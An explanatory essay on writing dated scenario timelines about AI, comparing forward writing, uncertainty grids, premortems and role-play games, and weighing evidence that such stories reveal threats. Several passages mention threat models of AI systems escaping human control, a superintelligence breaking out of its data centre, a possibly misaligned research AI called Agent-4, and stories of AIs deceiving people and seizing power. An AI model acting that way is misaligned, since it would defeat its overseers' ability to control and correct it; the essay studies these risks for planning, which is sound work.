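# Scenario timelines as a way to find AI threats, and the difference between low, medium and high AI futures

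## What a scenario timeline is and how one is written

A scenario timeline is a story about the future that starts in the present and puts dates on what happens next. Researchers, think tanks and bloggers write them about artificial intelligence (AI), largely to find dangers while there is still time to prepare. Scenario timelines borrow from two older forms, the forecast and the scenario, and readers easily confuse the three.

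A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability attached, precise enough that someone can score it later. A scenario describes one way the future could go. Its writer picks it because it is plausible and useful, and it need not be the likeliest course of events. A scenario timeline is a scenario that runs in order from the present, with dates on its events. A threat is a way in which serious harm could come about, in enough detail that someone could prepare for it. Here is one invented event, mass layoffs of office workers in 2028, in all four forms:

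| Form | The layoffs of 2028 in that form |
|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 15 per cent chance that employers in the United States will cut more than two million office jobs during 2028. |
| Scenario | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, learn to do most routine office work. Companies that had merely stopped hiring start to dismiss people, and cities that live on insurance and administration lose their tax base. |
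| Scenario timeline | Spring 2027: a developer sells an agent that handles invoices and claims without supervision. Autumn 2027: the large insurers stop hiring. March 2028: a recession begins, and the insurers take the occasion to dismiss a third of their staff. By December two million office workers have lost their jobs. |
| Threat | Office workers lose their jobs faster than unemployment insurance can carry them, because governments sized its funds for ordinary recessions. Households then default on their mortgages all at once. |

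Only the forecast can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. A forecaster who said 15 per cent gets 0.0225 if the layoffs do not happen and 0.7225 if they do. The threat no longer includes a date, so a government could act on it, say by enlarging the insurance fund, without accepting the details about March 2028 or the insurers.

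Most AI timelines also depend on two kinds of AI that not everyone agrees exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary widely. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) compares several. The weakest require only human-level results on particular tests. Stronger ones require an AI that can do whatever the average person can do on a computer, and the most demanding require one that can do whatever the smartest person can do on a computer. By the weaker definitions, the paper's own timeline already has AGI in the summer of 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much stricter definition in the instruction sheet for its writing workshop, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*. It requires AGI to be as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task,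 and faster and cheaper as well. Two timelines can therefore give different years for AGI even if they predict the same AI capabilities at the same times. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The workshop sheet suggests a gap about as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional.

Scenario writing predates its use for AI. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, routinely wrote out how a war might begin and spread. He and his co-author Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts how the oil company Shell took up the practice in the early 1970s. Shell's planners prepared several scenarios, including some in which the producing countries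 restricted supply and one in which growth continued without a crisis. The company's leaders did not predict the 1973 embargo, but they had already worked through a scenario that resembled it.

Scenario timelines took hold in AI around 2021, when AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) began collecting concrete, plausible future histories from small workshops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at AI Impacts and later joined OpenAI, believes he began his own timeline, *What 2026 Looks Like*, at one of these workshops. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a far larger timeline in which superhuman AI arrives within about three years. On its opening page, they invited readers to counter the story and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Chapin Lenthall-Cleary, Cole Gaboriault and Alicia Lopez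 wrote *A Medium Scenario* in response and published it on the blog The Pennsylvania Heretic on 1 June 2025. "Medium" is their label for a future in which AI has large effects without superintelligence. They wanted to illustrate one plausible future concretely and so identify threats to prepare against, not to predict exactly what would happen. They expected to be wrong about details and very probably about larger matters too.

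That stated purpose differs from that of *AI 2027*, which aimed at predictive accuracy and called its story a best guess. Planners in the Shell tradition would agree with *A Medium Scenario*. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, these planners consider a scenario plausible if it can happen, and they don't rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood. Both views are found among people who write AI timelines, and they go with different ways of working.

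### Forward from today

The most direct way to write a scenario timeline is to start from the world as it is, write the next few months, and keep asking what happens next. At each date, the writer also checks whether every company, government and electorate has done what its interests would lead it to do, given what has just happened. In the invented timeline above, the insurers stop hiring in autumn 2027 and the dismissals begin in March. If a governor facing re-election would probably act during those months, the writer has to add a hiring subsidy or a ban, and the layoffs come later or happen differently.

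The AI Futures workshop gives participants 75 minutes to write a scenario timeline. They spend the first 35 on the run-up to AGI, deciding when it arrives, who builds it, how far behind the others are, and how the builders train it and with what safety techniques. They also decide who finds out and how they react, whether anyone steals the model or the methods behind it, and what goals the system has, if "goals" is the right word. The other 40 minutes cover what follows, including whether the new systems automate AI research, how much faster research then goes, and whether AGI leads to superintelligence and, if not, why. Participants also decide who uses the systems, when the public gets them, whether governments coordinate, and what happens to humanity. The organisers ask for a best guess, as specific as the writer can make it, and rule out writing to entertain or to prove a point. They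 acknowledge that any forecast this specific will be inaccurate, but ask participants to make it as accurate as possible.

An earlier and longer version, which the organisers describe in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, split the road to superintelligence into five stages and then put people into groups of three. Each reader had to say what date they would expect for superintelligence if they had watched a colleague's story come true up to a given stage. The question turns a story back into something like a forecast, and it shows where two people part company. Nearly all of the 23 participants who filled in the feedback form thought the day a good use of time, though most got more out of the writing than out of the discussion. (People who gave up a day for a workshop are a friendly jury.)

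*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and rewritten. More than a hundred people commented. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, that the work took five people more than half a year. AI Impacts had recommended the same process on a smaller scale: write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until few complaints remain.

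Writers who work forward in time tend to discover how people would react to events. While still at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished timeline in which one company pulls ahead. Only when he had to write down what its rivals did next did he notice that, now a few months behind, they would suddenly have good reason to call for regulation and raise alarms about safety. Dating the events makes the writer explain how each stage leads to the next. Kokotajlo recalled that some participants at the vignettes workshop instead wrote a day in the life of someone in 2035 with an AI husband, which may make good fiction but leaves out how anyone got there.

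Scenario timelines deal poorly with events that do not follow from what the writer has already described. A writer who extrapolates a single path also carries their starting assumptions through it. For the 2028 presidential election, for example, the *AI 2027* team asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and went with a best guess. The workshop sheet has its own built-in assumption, since it tells participants to depict how AGI "is eventually created in year X". Someone who expects AI to stall for decades can only write in a very late year. The format also does not guarantee careful work. About 15 people entered the *AI 2027* contest, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. In one of them, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence abruptly breaks out of its data centre and takes over.

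### From a grid of uncertainties

A writer who distrusts a single path can instead list open questions and combine the answers into scenarios. Foresight specialists call this morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used it between August 2024 and April 2025 and published its method along with the scenarios.

The team first listed 25 parameters, each a development that could change a major policy or investment decision. It cut the list to nine by removing parameters that were mainly causes or effects of others on the list. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer for automated AI research is "yes" once AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, too many to write up, so the team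 looked for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or useless to a decision-maker. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total. The team judged, for instance, that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up its own development.

The team turned what remained into about ten narratives, written year by year, so the grid method also ends in forward writing. They then revised the narratives using comments from 20 outside experts. One revision split the story of an arms race in two, because some experts expected a long stand-off where the first draft had a war. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five core scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and in how many developers share the lead. The team considered giving each scenario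 a likelihood but decided against it.

A grid makes people write futures they do not personally expect. One of the five, Plateau, has AI running into technical limits and settling into narrow uses. A team that had only extrapolated its own hunches about rapid progress might never have reached it. The danger is in ruling out combinations of answers, which looks like logic but is mostly judgement. For a world without a treaty, the team ruled out any combination of a clear front-runner (one developer at least a year ahead of all others) and a narrow American lead (the best American developer less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one). Taken literally, those two answers are compatible if the front-runner is Chinese, so the rule removes a future that many Western policymakers would want to read about.

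The team also deliberately dropped futures in which nobody misuses powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a large scale, and kept those in which people do. It explained that the dropped futures were less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. This is a reasonable choice for a search for threats, but it means that the number of bad endings does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

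The grid does not cover the office layoffs. The original parameters included "job loss", defined as American unemployment at least five percentage points higher because of AI, but the team set it aside because they considered it a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. The layoffs therefore enter a scenario only if the person writing it up happens to think of them.

Abdelwahed and colleagues similarly object that the usual scenario workshop considers only a handful of factors, often combines just two of them into four themes, and costs too much to repeat when conditions change. They also point out that the resulting grid gives end states but not the sequences of events leading to them. Their program, Polyscene, searches for those sequences. Given the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and a limit of five events per story, it put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries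 at war, including all three wars that broke out among the six over the next five years. This result is encouraging, but a large reservation is that the researchers wrote the program's rules and chose its test cases after the wars had started.

### Backward from a bad outcome

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, works backwards from an outcome. He supposes that within a decade or so the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and then asks what could have led there.

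He first sorts the possible answers into families that may overlap. People could use AI for a catastrophe, by cyberattack or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI systems could escape human control. A small group could seize power at home, or authoritarian states could gain the upper hand abroad. The last family, which he calls the "hot mess", covers disasters with no single cause. For each family he then looks for the barrier that would have to fail. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, so a defender can screen orders for synthetic DNA in addition to making models refuse dangerous questions. Finally, he compares remedies across families, which can reveal conflicts that a writer working on one story at a time could easily miss. For example, restricting advanced models to a few trusted users helps against terrorists but also makes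 a seizure of power easier.

Barak guesses that if things do end badly, they will end in a hot mess, and he sketches one. It opens with job losses that the public blames on AI. Public opinion turns against AI, data centre construction slows, and computing power runs short. Companies reserve what they have for their richest clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and keeps all new models from the general public. The most advanced systems are now used only inside the laboratories and for national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other, and one of them comes to believe that it has a brief advantage and should strike first. The think tank's grid left out layoffs because it treated them as a consequence, but in this scenario they start the series of events that ends in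 war.

The chain has no dates, and Barak warns against taking even "2030" literally, so it is a scenario but not a timeline. It doesn't specify whether a government would have three years or three weeks between the attack and the arms race, which matters for planning. Working backward also makes it easy to cheat without noticing. Given a fixed ending and enough links, a writer can connect it to almost any beginning, and the procedure doesn't require checking whether each actor would really take the step the plot requires. The search also starts from disasters someone has already named. Barak acknowledges this limit by including a catch-all family, because he expects the worst to come from a combination that he cannot specify in advance.

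### By role-play

In a role-play, the author gives up control of the characters. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), which first appeared in 2019, reviews ways of exploring AI's future, from novels to expert surveys, and finds too few realistic role-plays among them. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, was already developing one, which became the game Intelligence Rising.

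*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports on more than 30 role-play sessions with between three and 70 participants. A game usually lasts four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players take roles such as a president or the head of a company. In every turn they negotiate and choose some actions in secret and others in public. The facilitator then decides what each action achieves, sometimes using random numbers, and tells the players how the world has changed. Players should be realistic but not timid, and the designers suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks only 10 per cent likely. After the last turn, players learn what the others had hidden and debate what was believable. A more structured version has eight fixed roles, divided among the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent.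 Its players assign scarce AI talent to research projects, and dice determine whether the projects succeed.

The case for acting out scenarios rests on a finding about conflicts that Avin and colleagues take from the forecasting literature. Both experts and novices did very badly at predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened, but they can't do that for a game about 2035, so the finding gives only limited support to the AI games.

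Players make moves the author would not have made. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 such exercises, and stopped writing to play when it reached the strangest part of its story. Kokotajlo told Sun that in one game, somebody proposed that the superhuman AIs build a working lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's cabinets every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made previously unverifiable agreements possible. The president also used the device to test the loyalty of his own people. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. The team had not considered any of this beforehand. Patterns across games can also be informative. In almost all of their games, Avin and colleagues saw players keep putting every resource they could spare into pursuing more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising.

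However, the games are limited by what their players and facilitators know. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants but little idea of what the head of an AI laboratory does. In the free-form games, the outcome of every action depended on the facilitator's own view of the world. The designers also compress technological change into a few years, partly for drama, and tell players so at the end of each session. Another limit is that players take the roles of powerful people. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a population that was mostly content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. The facilitator decided that the population was content, and no one played the unemployed. Avin and colleagues list the missing viewpoint among the game's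 shortcomings and suggest that later versions could add such roles.

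## The argument that writing dated stories reveals threats

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez wrote *A Medium Scenario* to find threats, even though they expected to get many things wrong. The reasoning behind that choice can be set out in five steps:

1. People who hold general views about the future of AI leave out many of the steps between today and the outcome they expect.
2. A writer who tells the story in order, with dates, has to state those steps.
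3. Once the steps are on paper, the writer or a reader notices dangers, and gaps in plans, that they had overlooked.
4. Some of these dangers are real, and people can prepare for them.
5. So writing such stories is worth the effort.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises, because it also assumes that no other method would find the same dangers with less effort, and that publishing the story does not do more harm than the warning prevents. Those two assumptions are easier to dispute than the first two premises.

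### What general views leave out

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends the early premises in detail in its 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group challenges anyone with a policy for AGI to write a plausible scenario in which that policy makes the world better, and it thinks many proposals would fail the test. The test checks a single plan, whereas Shell's planners explored a range of futures.

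One of the post's examples is the call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. Someone who tries to write this down has to decide which countries take part, who owns the computers and who can stop a project. Without those answers, they have endorsed little more than democracy. Another example is the aim of beating China in a race to AGI. The post quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what America would do after it won. Suppose an American company shows off its AGI and China, alarmed, needs a year to build its own. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese projects, asking the United Nations to ban rival systems, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence, or just enjoying the economic growth. All of these policies are compatible with the aim of beating China, but they carry very different dangers.

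General statements sometimes leave out steps for good reason, though. Barak's advice to screen orders for synthetic DNA applies whichever terrorist group places the order, so a story about one particular group would add little. A busy official can also take in a principle quickly, while a scenario takes time to read, as the AI Futures Project concedes. The project considers the test most useful for grand plans, which depend on many things happening in the right order. For a smaller measure, it suggests writing out your default picture of the future, adding the measure and seeing what changes. If nothing does, you can look for a scenario in which the measure would matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much you had to change your default picture to reach it. This division seems reasonable, because the first premise applies to plans with many dependent steps, and much less to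 a single barrier that works against many attackers.

### Whether dates make a writer explain

Writers can put a date on an event without explaining it. "In June 2028 the two governments sign a treaty" gives no reason for either to sign. The AI Futures Project admits that people can finish a scenario more confident than before and still be confused about the parts they glossed over. It still believes that a scenario clears up more confusion than an abstract argument does, though it offers no evidence for this. It relies on outside reviewers to find the confusion that remains.

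The group's main way to avoid glossing over problems is to ask at each date whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits it faces. For example, two countries that would otherwise race towards AGI have reason to look for ways out of a treaty, so a writer who has them simply comply has assumed goodwill without noticing. The group also suggests testing a draft by asking what would happen if making AI safe were much harder than expected, if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AGI came late enough for China to make all its own chips.

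One commenter on the post thought the equilibrium test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television over AGI, neither country's interests would change, but the commenter was certain that American policy would. The post already covers part of this objection, since actors may fail to pursue their interests as long as the writer gives the reason. That is a fair answer when testing a treaty, but it is less satisfying in a search for threats, because a writer who removes every foolish step will also remove the disasters that start with one.

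Dates also don't correct a wrong starting assumption. The post discusses the proposal that governments should retrain workers displaced by AGI, as they did in earlier waves of automation. In its scenario, AGI automates all knowledge work. Office workers move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human, but there may not be enough of these, and automated researchers may soon solve robotics and automate the manual jobs too. Retraining looks hopeless in that story. In the invented layoffs of 2028, however, the AI agents only do routine office work, and a dismissed claims handler might well retrain as a nurse. The stories lead to different conclusions about retraining because they start from different assumptions about what AI can do. Writing them out lets a reader see and dispute those assumptions, which is harder with a bare recommendation for or against retraining.

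### A pause with no way to check it

The AI Futures Project's best evidence for the third premise comes from its own work. After *AI 2027*, the team began a scenario about what the American government should do. It wanted the United States and China in the story to agree to pause development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best people. Each side would need to check that the other had stopped, and the team realised that much of the technology to do this did not exist. It added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. The team also changed its priorities for real policy.

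The team almost certainly already knew that treaties need checking. In one of its own role-playing games, a lie detector had made possible agreements that could not otherwise have been verified. The draft added the order of events. If a pause must begin in 2028, say, and the verification equipment takes two years to develop, someone has to fund it in 2026. A list of sensible policies can include both a pause and research on verification without anyone noticing that the research has to start years earlier, which is a reason to date events as well as describe them.

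This is still only one case, reported by people who are promoting the method. They might have noticed the problem anyway, perhaps by talking to an arms control specialist for an afternoon. The problem was also a gap in a plan rather than a new way for serious harm to occur, although it would matter a great deal if a government relied on the plan.

The post also considers proposals to make AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. How much such a law would help depends on the story chosen. In the world of *AI 2027*, the leading American company is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold. The company is not sure that Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it would give up its lead by shutting Agent-4 down. The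 threat of a lawsuit does little to resolve this dilemma. But a supporter of liability may be worried about criminals who misuse AI, and in a story about them the courts are still working and the company still has reason to fear damages. According to the post, this is a fair reply, and the discussion can then move on to which story is more plausible.

The group therefore claims less for the test than its title might suggest. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A good blueprint is not enough to win the contract, but a client can reasonably reject a builder who has none.

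### What experiments have measured

Testimony of this kind cannot show what the team would have found without a story. To learn that, researchers need to compare people who use a method with people who don't, and the method closest to story-writing that they have tested is the premortem. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a team that supposes, at the start of a project, that the project has already failed. Its members then explain what went wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Each person first writes down reasons alone. The group then collects them one by one, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Barak's exercise, which begins with a disastrous 2030, is in effect a premortem for the arrival of AGI.

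Klein supported the method with a single 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In *The premortem*, Collins checked this against the study and found that Klein had overstated the result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the extra ones may be valuable or worthless.

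Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. According to Collins, they had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions, among them a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The researchers credited the premortem's effect to treating the plan's failure as certain and concentrating on the reasons for it. Lower confidence is an improvement if people had trusted a bad plan, but it does not show how many of the plan's real weaknesses they found.

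A smaller study separates the effect of imagining failure from the effect of treating an outcome as certain. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded completely, and a third group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed significantly from the third group, losing more confidence. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or together made no detectable difference, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

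If these results carry over to scenarios, they support working backward from a disaster, because a writer who works forward from today towards a best guess never has to assume that things went wrong. The experiments did not test whether dates help, and dates are the most important part of the case for timelines.

One experiment did come close to counting threats. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. Collins describes the design of the version published in 2016. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70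 for both creativity and plausibility. Because the exercise was based on a real project, the panel could also check whether the teams had found the potentially catastrophic problems that had surprised the original planners. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding those problems.

This is the most encouraging result for the third and fourth premises, since some of the risks the teams found had proved real. But 101 people in teams of that size make 17 to 25 teams, so roughly ten teams used each method. The teams also worked on a narrow engineering problem and had relevant experience, while nobody has comparable experience of AGI.

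Organisations that use premortems also report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site, and reported that the technique had made teams much better at identifying risks. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a former leader of an outside review team for the Pentagon recalls a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts between 2002 and 2007. He and his co-author write that the team learned something new from every premortem. Both accounts come from satisfied users, however, and neither has the comparison with another method that makes Gallop's experiment useful.

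Scenario planning resembles a scenario timeline more closely than a premortem does, but the evidence for it is thinner. Frith and Tapinos (2020) note in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but few show how any feature of the process produces a particular result. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a systematic review, calls the research "Populist Science" because it is highly relevant to practitioners but weak in theory and method. According to Oliver (2023), the evidence that organisations successfully turn scenarios into strategy is tenuous. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of scenario evaluations focused on public policy, ends by listing areas where researchers still need to build up evidence.

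These reviewers mostly asked whether scenarios help organisations make strategy. To learn whether scenarios reveal threats, a researcher would have to give similar groups different methods, record the dangers each group named, and wait to see which were real. For a torpedo from a finished project, the researcher could check the answers against existing records, but no such records exist yet for a story about AI in 2035.

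### Which threats deserve preparation

Identifying a real danger helps a planner only if someone then acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. If teams don't act on warnings about their own games, there is little reason to expect a government to rebuild its unemployment insurance because of a story.

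Writers can also produce threats faster than anyone can prepare for them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, acknowledges that researchers have not settled which threats are both plausible and large enough to endanger humanity's future. A massive cyberattack, for instance, would probably not be large enough. But it could still weaken a society's ability to deal with something worse, or serve as a warning that leads people to act in time, so planners cannot simply ignore it.

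Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and review. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The war only has to be plausible, have grave consequences and require preparation. By this reasoning, the fourth premise does not require proof that a threat will materialise, but preparation costs money, so the premise still requires some way to choose among threats.

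Forecasts can help with the choice once people have used a story to find the questions. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change the odds, and they recommend conditional questions. For the layoffs, one such question is how much the chance of mass dismissals would fall if states paid insurers to keep hiring. Convergence Analysis also recommends scenarios, partly as a way to identify what to forecast.

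Forecasting alone has a poor record on AI, at least in the contests the group cites. In 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus launched a tournament on AI progress, in which predictions did only slightly better than chance. Other analysts judged Metaculus's predictions on a different set of AI questions more favourably. In a later tournament on risks to human survival, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed about AI after months of debate.

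*AI 2027* took a team many months, whereas Gallop's teams needed 45 minutes. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. A cautious planner could start with a premortem, which is quick and has some experimental support, and write a dated story when the order of events seems to matter, as it did with the pause. This would save much of the effort and does not assume that scenarios are generally better at finding threats, which no experiment has established.

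### Finding only what the writer already feared

Searching for threats this way can look circular, because the writer chooses the events, decides how everyone responds and judges whether the result is plausible, without any test against real events. Writers also choose the threats they already fear, such as runaway AI or unemployment. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe two biases that affect groups in scenario workshops: tunnel vision, which draws people towards familiar futures, and anchoring, which pulls every story towards the first assumption someone made. Scenario planning is supposed to counter these biases, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The AI Futures Project itself calls anchoring on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and the risk is greater because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

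One reply is that a person can know all the parts of a danger without having connected them. Kokotajlo knew that companies have rivals and that rivals can lobby for regulation, but he connected the two only when he wrote his unpublished timeline. Methods that take up one uncertainty at a time tend to miss such connections. Convergence Analysis gives the example of two researchers, Hua and Belfield, who wanted to know how well European competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development. Their uncertainties allowed 486 combinations, so they examined each uncertainty separately. This was practical, but it could not reveal a problem that appears only when, say, development is very fast and states rather than companies are in charge. A story describes one of the 486 combinations, so it could reveal such a problem, but only within that combination.

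Someone else may also have the missing knowledge. Collins retells Klein's case of a team that was building software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team used it. Writers of timelines can get a similar benefit by showing drafts to people in other occupations. An insurance claims handler might notice that the layoffs in the story leave no one to deal with disputed claims, and that a bad storm in 2028 would leave thousands of households waiting for money.

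Checklists can help with threats that the reviewers also miss. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked at techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They recommend both scenario analysis and the fishbone method, in which people start from a risk and repeatedly ask how it might occur. They recommend lists and classifications of known risks more strongly than either, and they advise companies not to rely on any single technique. After finishing a draft, a writer could go through a list of known risks to see which ones the story leaves out.

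Part of the objection still holds. Even the program Polyscene, which has no preference among futures, misses things. In a test on shipping routes that also started from January 2021, it found the blockage of the Suez Canal that March and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but it missed the production stops of January 2024. It can combine only the kinds of events that its programmers have described. Human writers can draw on far more kinds of events, but they too must have heard of something, or at least imagined it, before they can put it in a story. The third premise is therefore most convincing for combinations and sequences of familiar developments. It gives much less reason to expect that a writer will discover a kind of danger nobody has thought of.

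### Stories that help to cause what they describe

Bank runs are the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Depositors hear that a bank will fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Sarma and colleagues call this kind of influence reflexivity and count it among the limitations of current AGI forecasting. A published scenario could also fulfil itself, in several ways.

The most worrying risk of publishing a scenario is its effect on governments. Officials in Washington might read that a Chinese company is two months behind and conclude that there is no time for safety tests. American companies would then speed up. Officials in Beijing, having read the same story, would see this and put more money into their own programme. The race would become as close as the story described, partly because both sides believed it. Predicted layoffs could have a similar effect, since an insurer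 that expects its competitors to dismiss a third of their staff may decide to go first. Investors have already reacted to one published AI scenario. A description of a threat that is detailed enough to help defenders prepare may also help criminals attempt it.

Another worry is specific to AI. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of published text, including stories in which AI systems deceive people and seize power, and a model might learn from these stories that advanced AIs behave this way. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Even if the worry is justified, one more scenario would probably add little, because the training text already includes decades of science fiction about murderous machines.

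Defenders of publication can reply that warnings sometimes prevent the events they describe. Whether a story does more to cause or to prevent an event depends largely on what its readers can do about it. Depositors who read that their bank may fail protect themselves by withdrawing money, which makes the failure more likely. But a state that reads about the layoffs can enlarge its unemployment fund, which makes the mortgage defaults less likely. So a writer can ask what the story's likely readers would do if they believed it and cared only about themselves. By that standard, a scenario about an underfunded insurance scheme is fairly safe to publish, but one about a close race between two armed powers is not, unless it also gives both a reason to slow down.

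Staying silent would not necessarily be safer in that second case. Politicians already talk about beating China without any scenario to prompt them, and Gwern's question about the year after the victory is more likely than the slogan to reduce a reader's enthusiasm. Authors can also keep scenarios private. A government department or company that wants to find holes in its own plan doesn't need to publish the result, and authors can share a scenario that would mainly help attackers with only the few people able to defend against them. Private scenarios get fewer reviewers, though, and the AI Futures Project relies on reviewers to catch what the writer glossed over.

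If stories do influence events, people can also use them to promote good outcomes. The AI Futures Project planned its scenario about American policy as a recommendation, accompanied by a set of policies. Convergence Analysis calls a path by which humanity avoids catastrophe a "theory of victory", and notes that researchers have published far less about such paths than about threats. It suggests that they may be more useful than threats for judging a strategy, since it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than a plan to avoid many.

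## Why an improbable story can describe a probable threat

The layoffs that the timeline imagines for 2028 will almost certainly not happen as described, with a recession starting in March and insurers dismissing a third of their staff. Every detail a writer adds is another thing that can turn out wrong, even if that detail lets a reader see the danger. But the threat can be much more likely than the story, so a reader deciding whether to prepare has to judge the two separately.

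Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) and the last factor is at most 1. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that American employers will cut two million office jobs during 2028, and a 40 per cent chance that insurers would go first if that happened. The chance of both is 0.15 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. Each detail added to a story therefore lowers its probability, unless the detail is certain.

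### Ten steps, three steps and twenty stories

A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even though few readers would object to any single step.

Suppose the threat needs only three of the ten steps. If none of the steps affects the chances of the others, all three happen with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The threat is then slightly more likely than not, even though the whole story will probably turn out wrong.

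Steps in a good story are rarely independent, however, because the writer has chosen them so that one leads to the next. The probability of the threat therefore depends on which three steps it requires. If it requires the first three, its probability is still 51 per cent, because each 80 per cent is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If it requires the last three, and these cannot happen without the other seven, its probability is 11 per cent, the same as the whole story's. But if the last three are sure to happen whenever one of the first seven fails, its probability is almost 90 per cent. The writer can narrow this range only by asking what would happen to the threat if an early step failed.

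A threat can also appear in several stories. If it appears in twenty mutually exclusive stories (no two can both come true) and each has a probability of 2 per cent, the threat has a probability of at least 40 per cent. The probability could be higher, since the threat may also occur in stories that nobody has written. A critic could rightly call each of the twenty stories very unlikely without giving any reason to doubt the combined figure.

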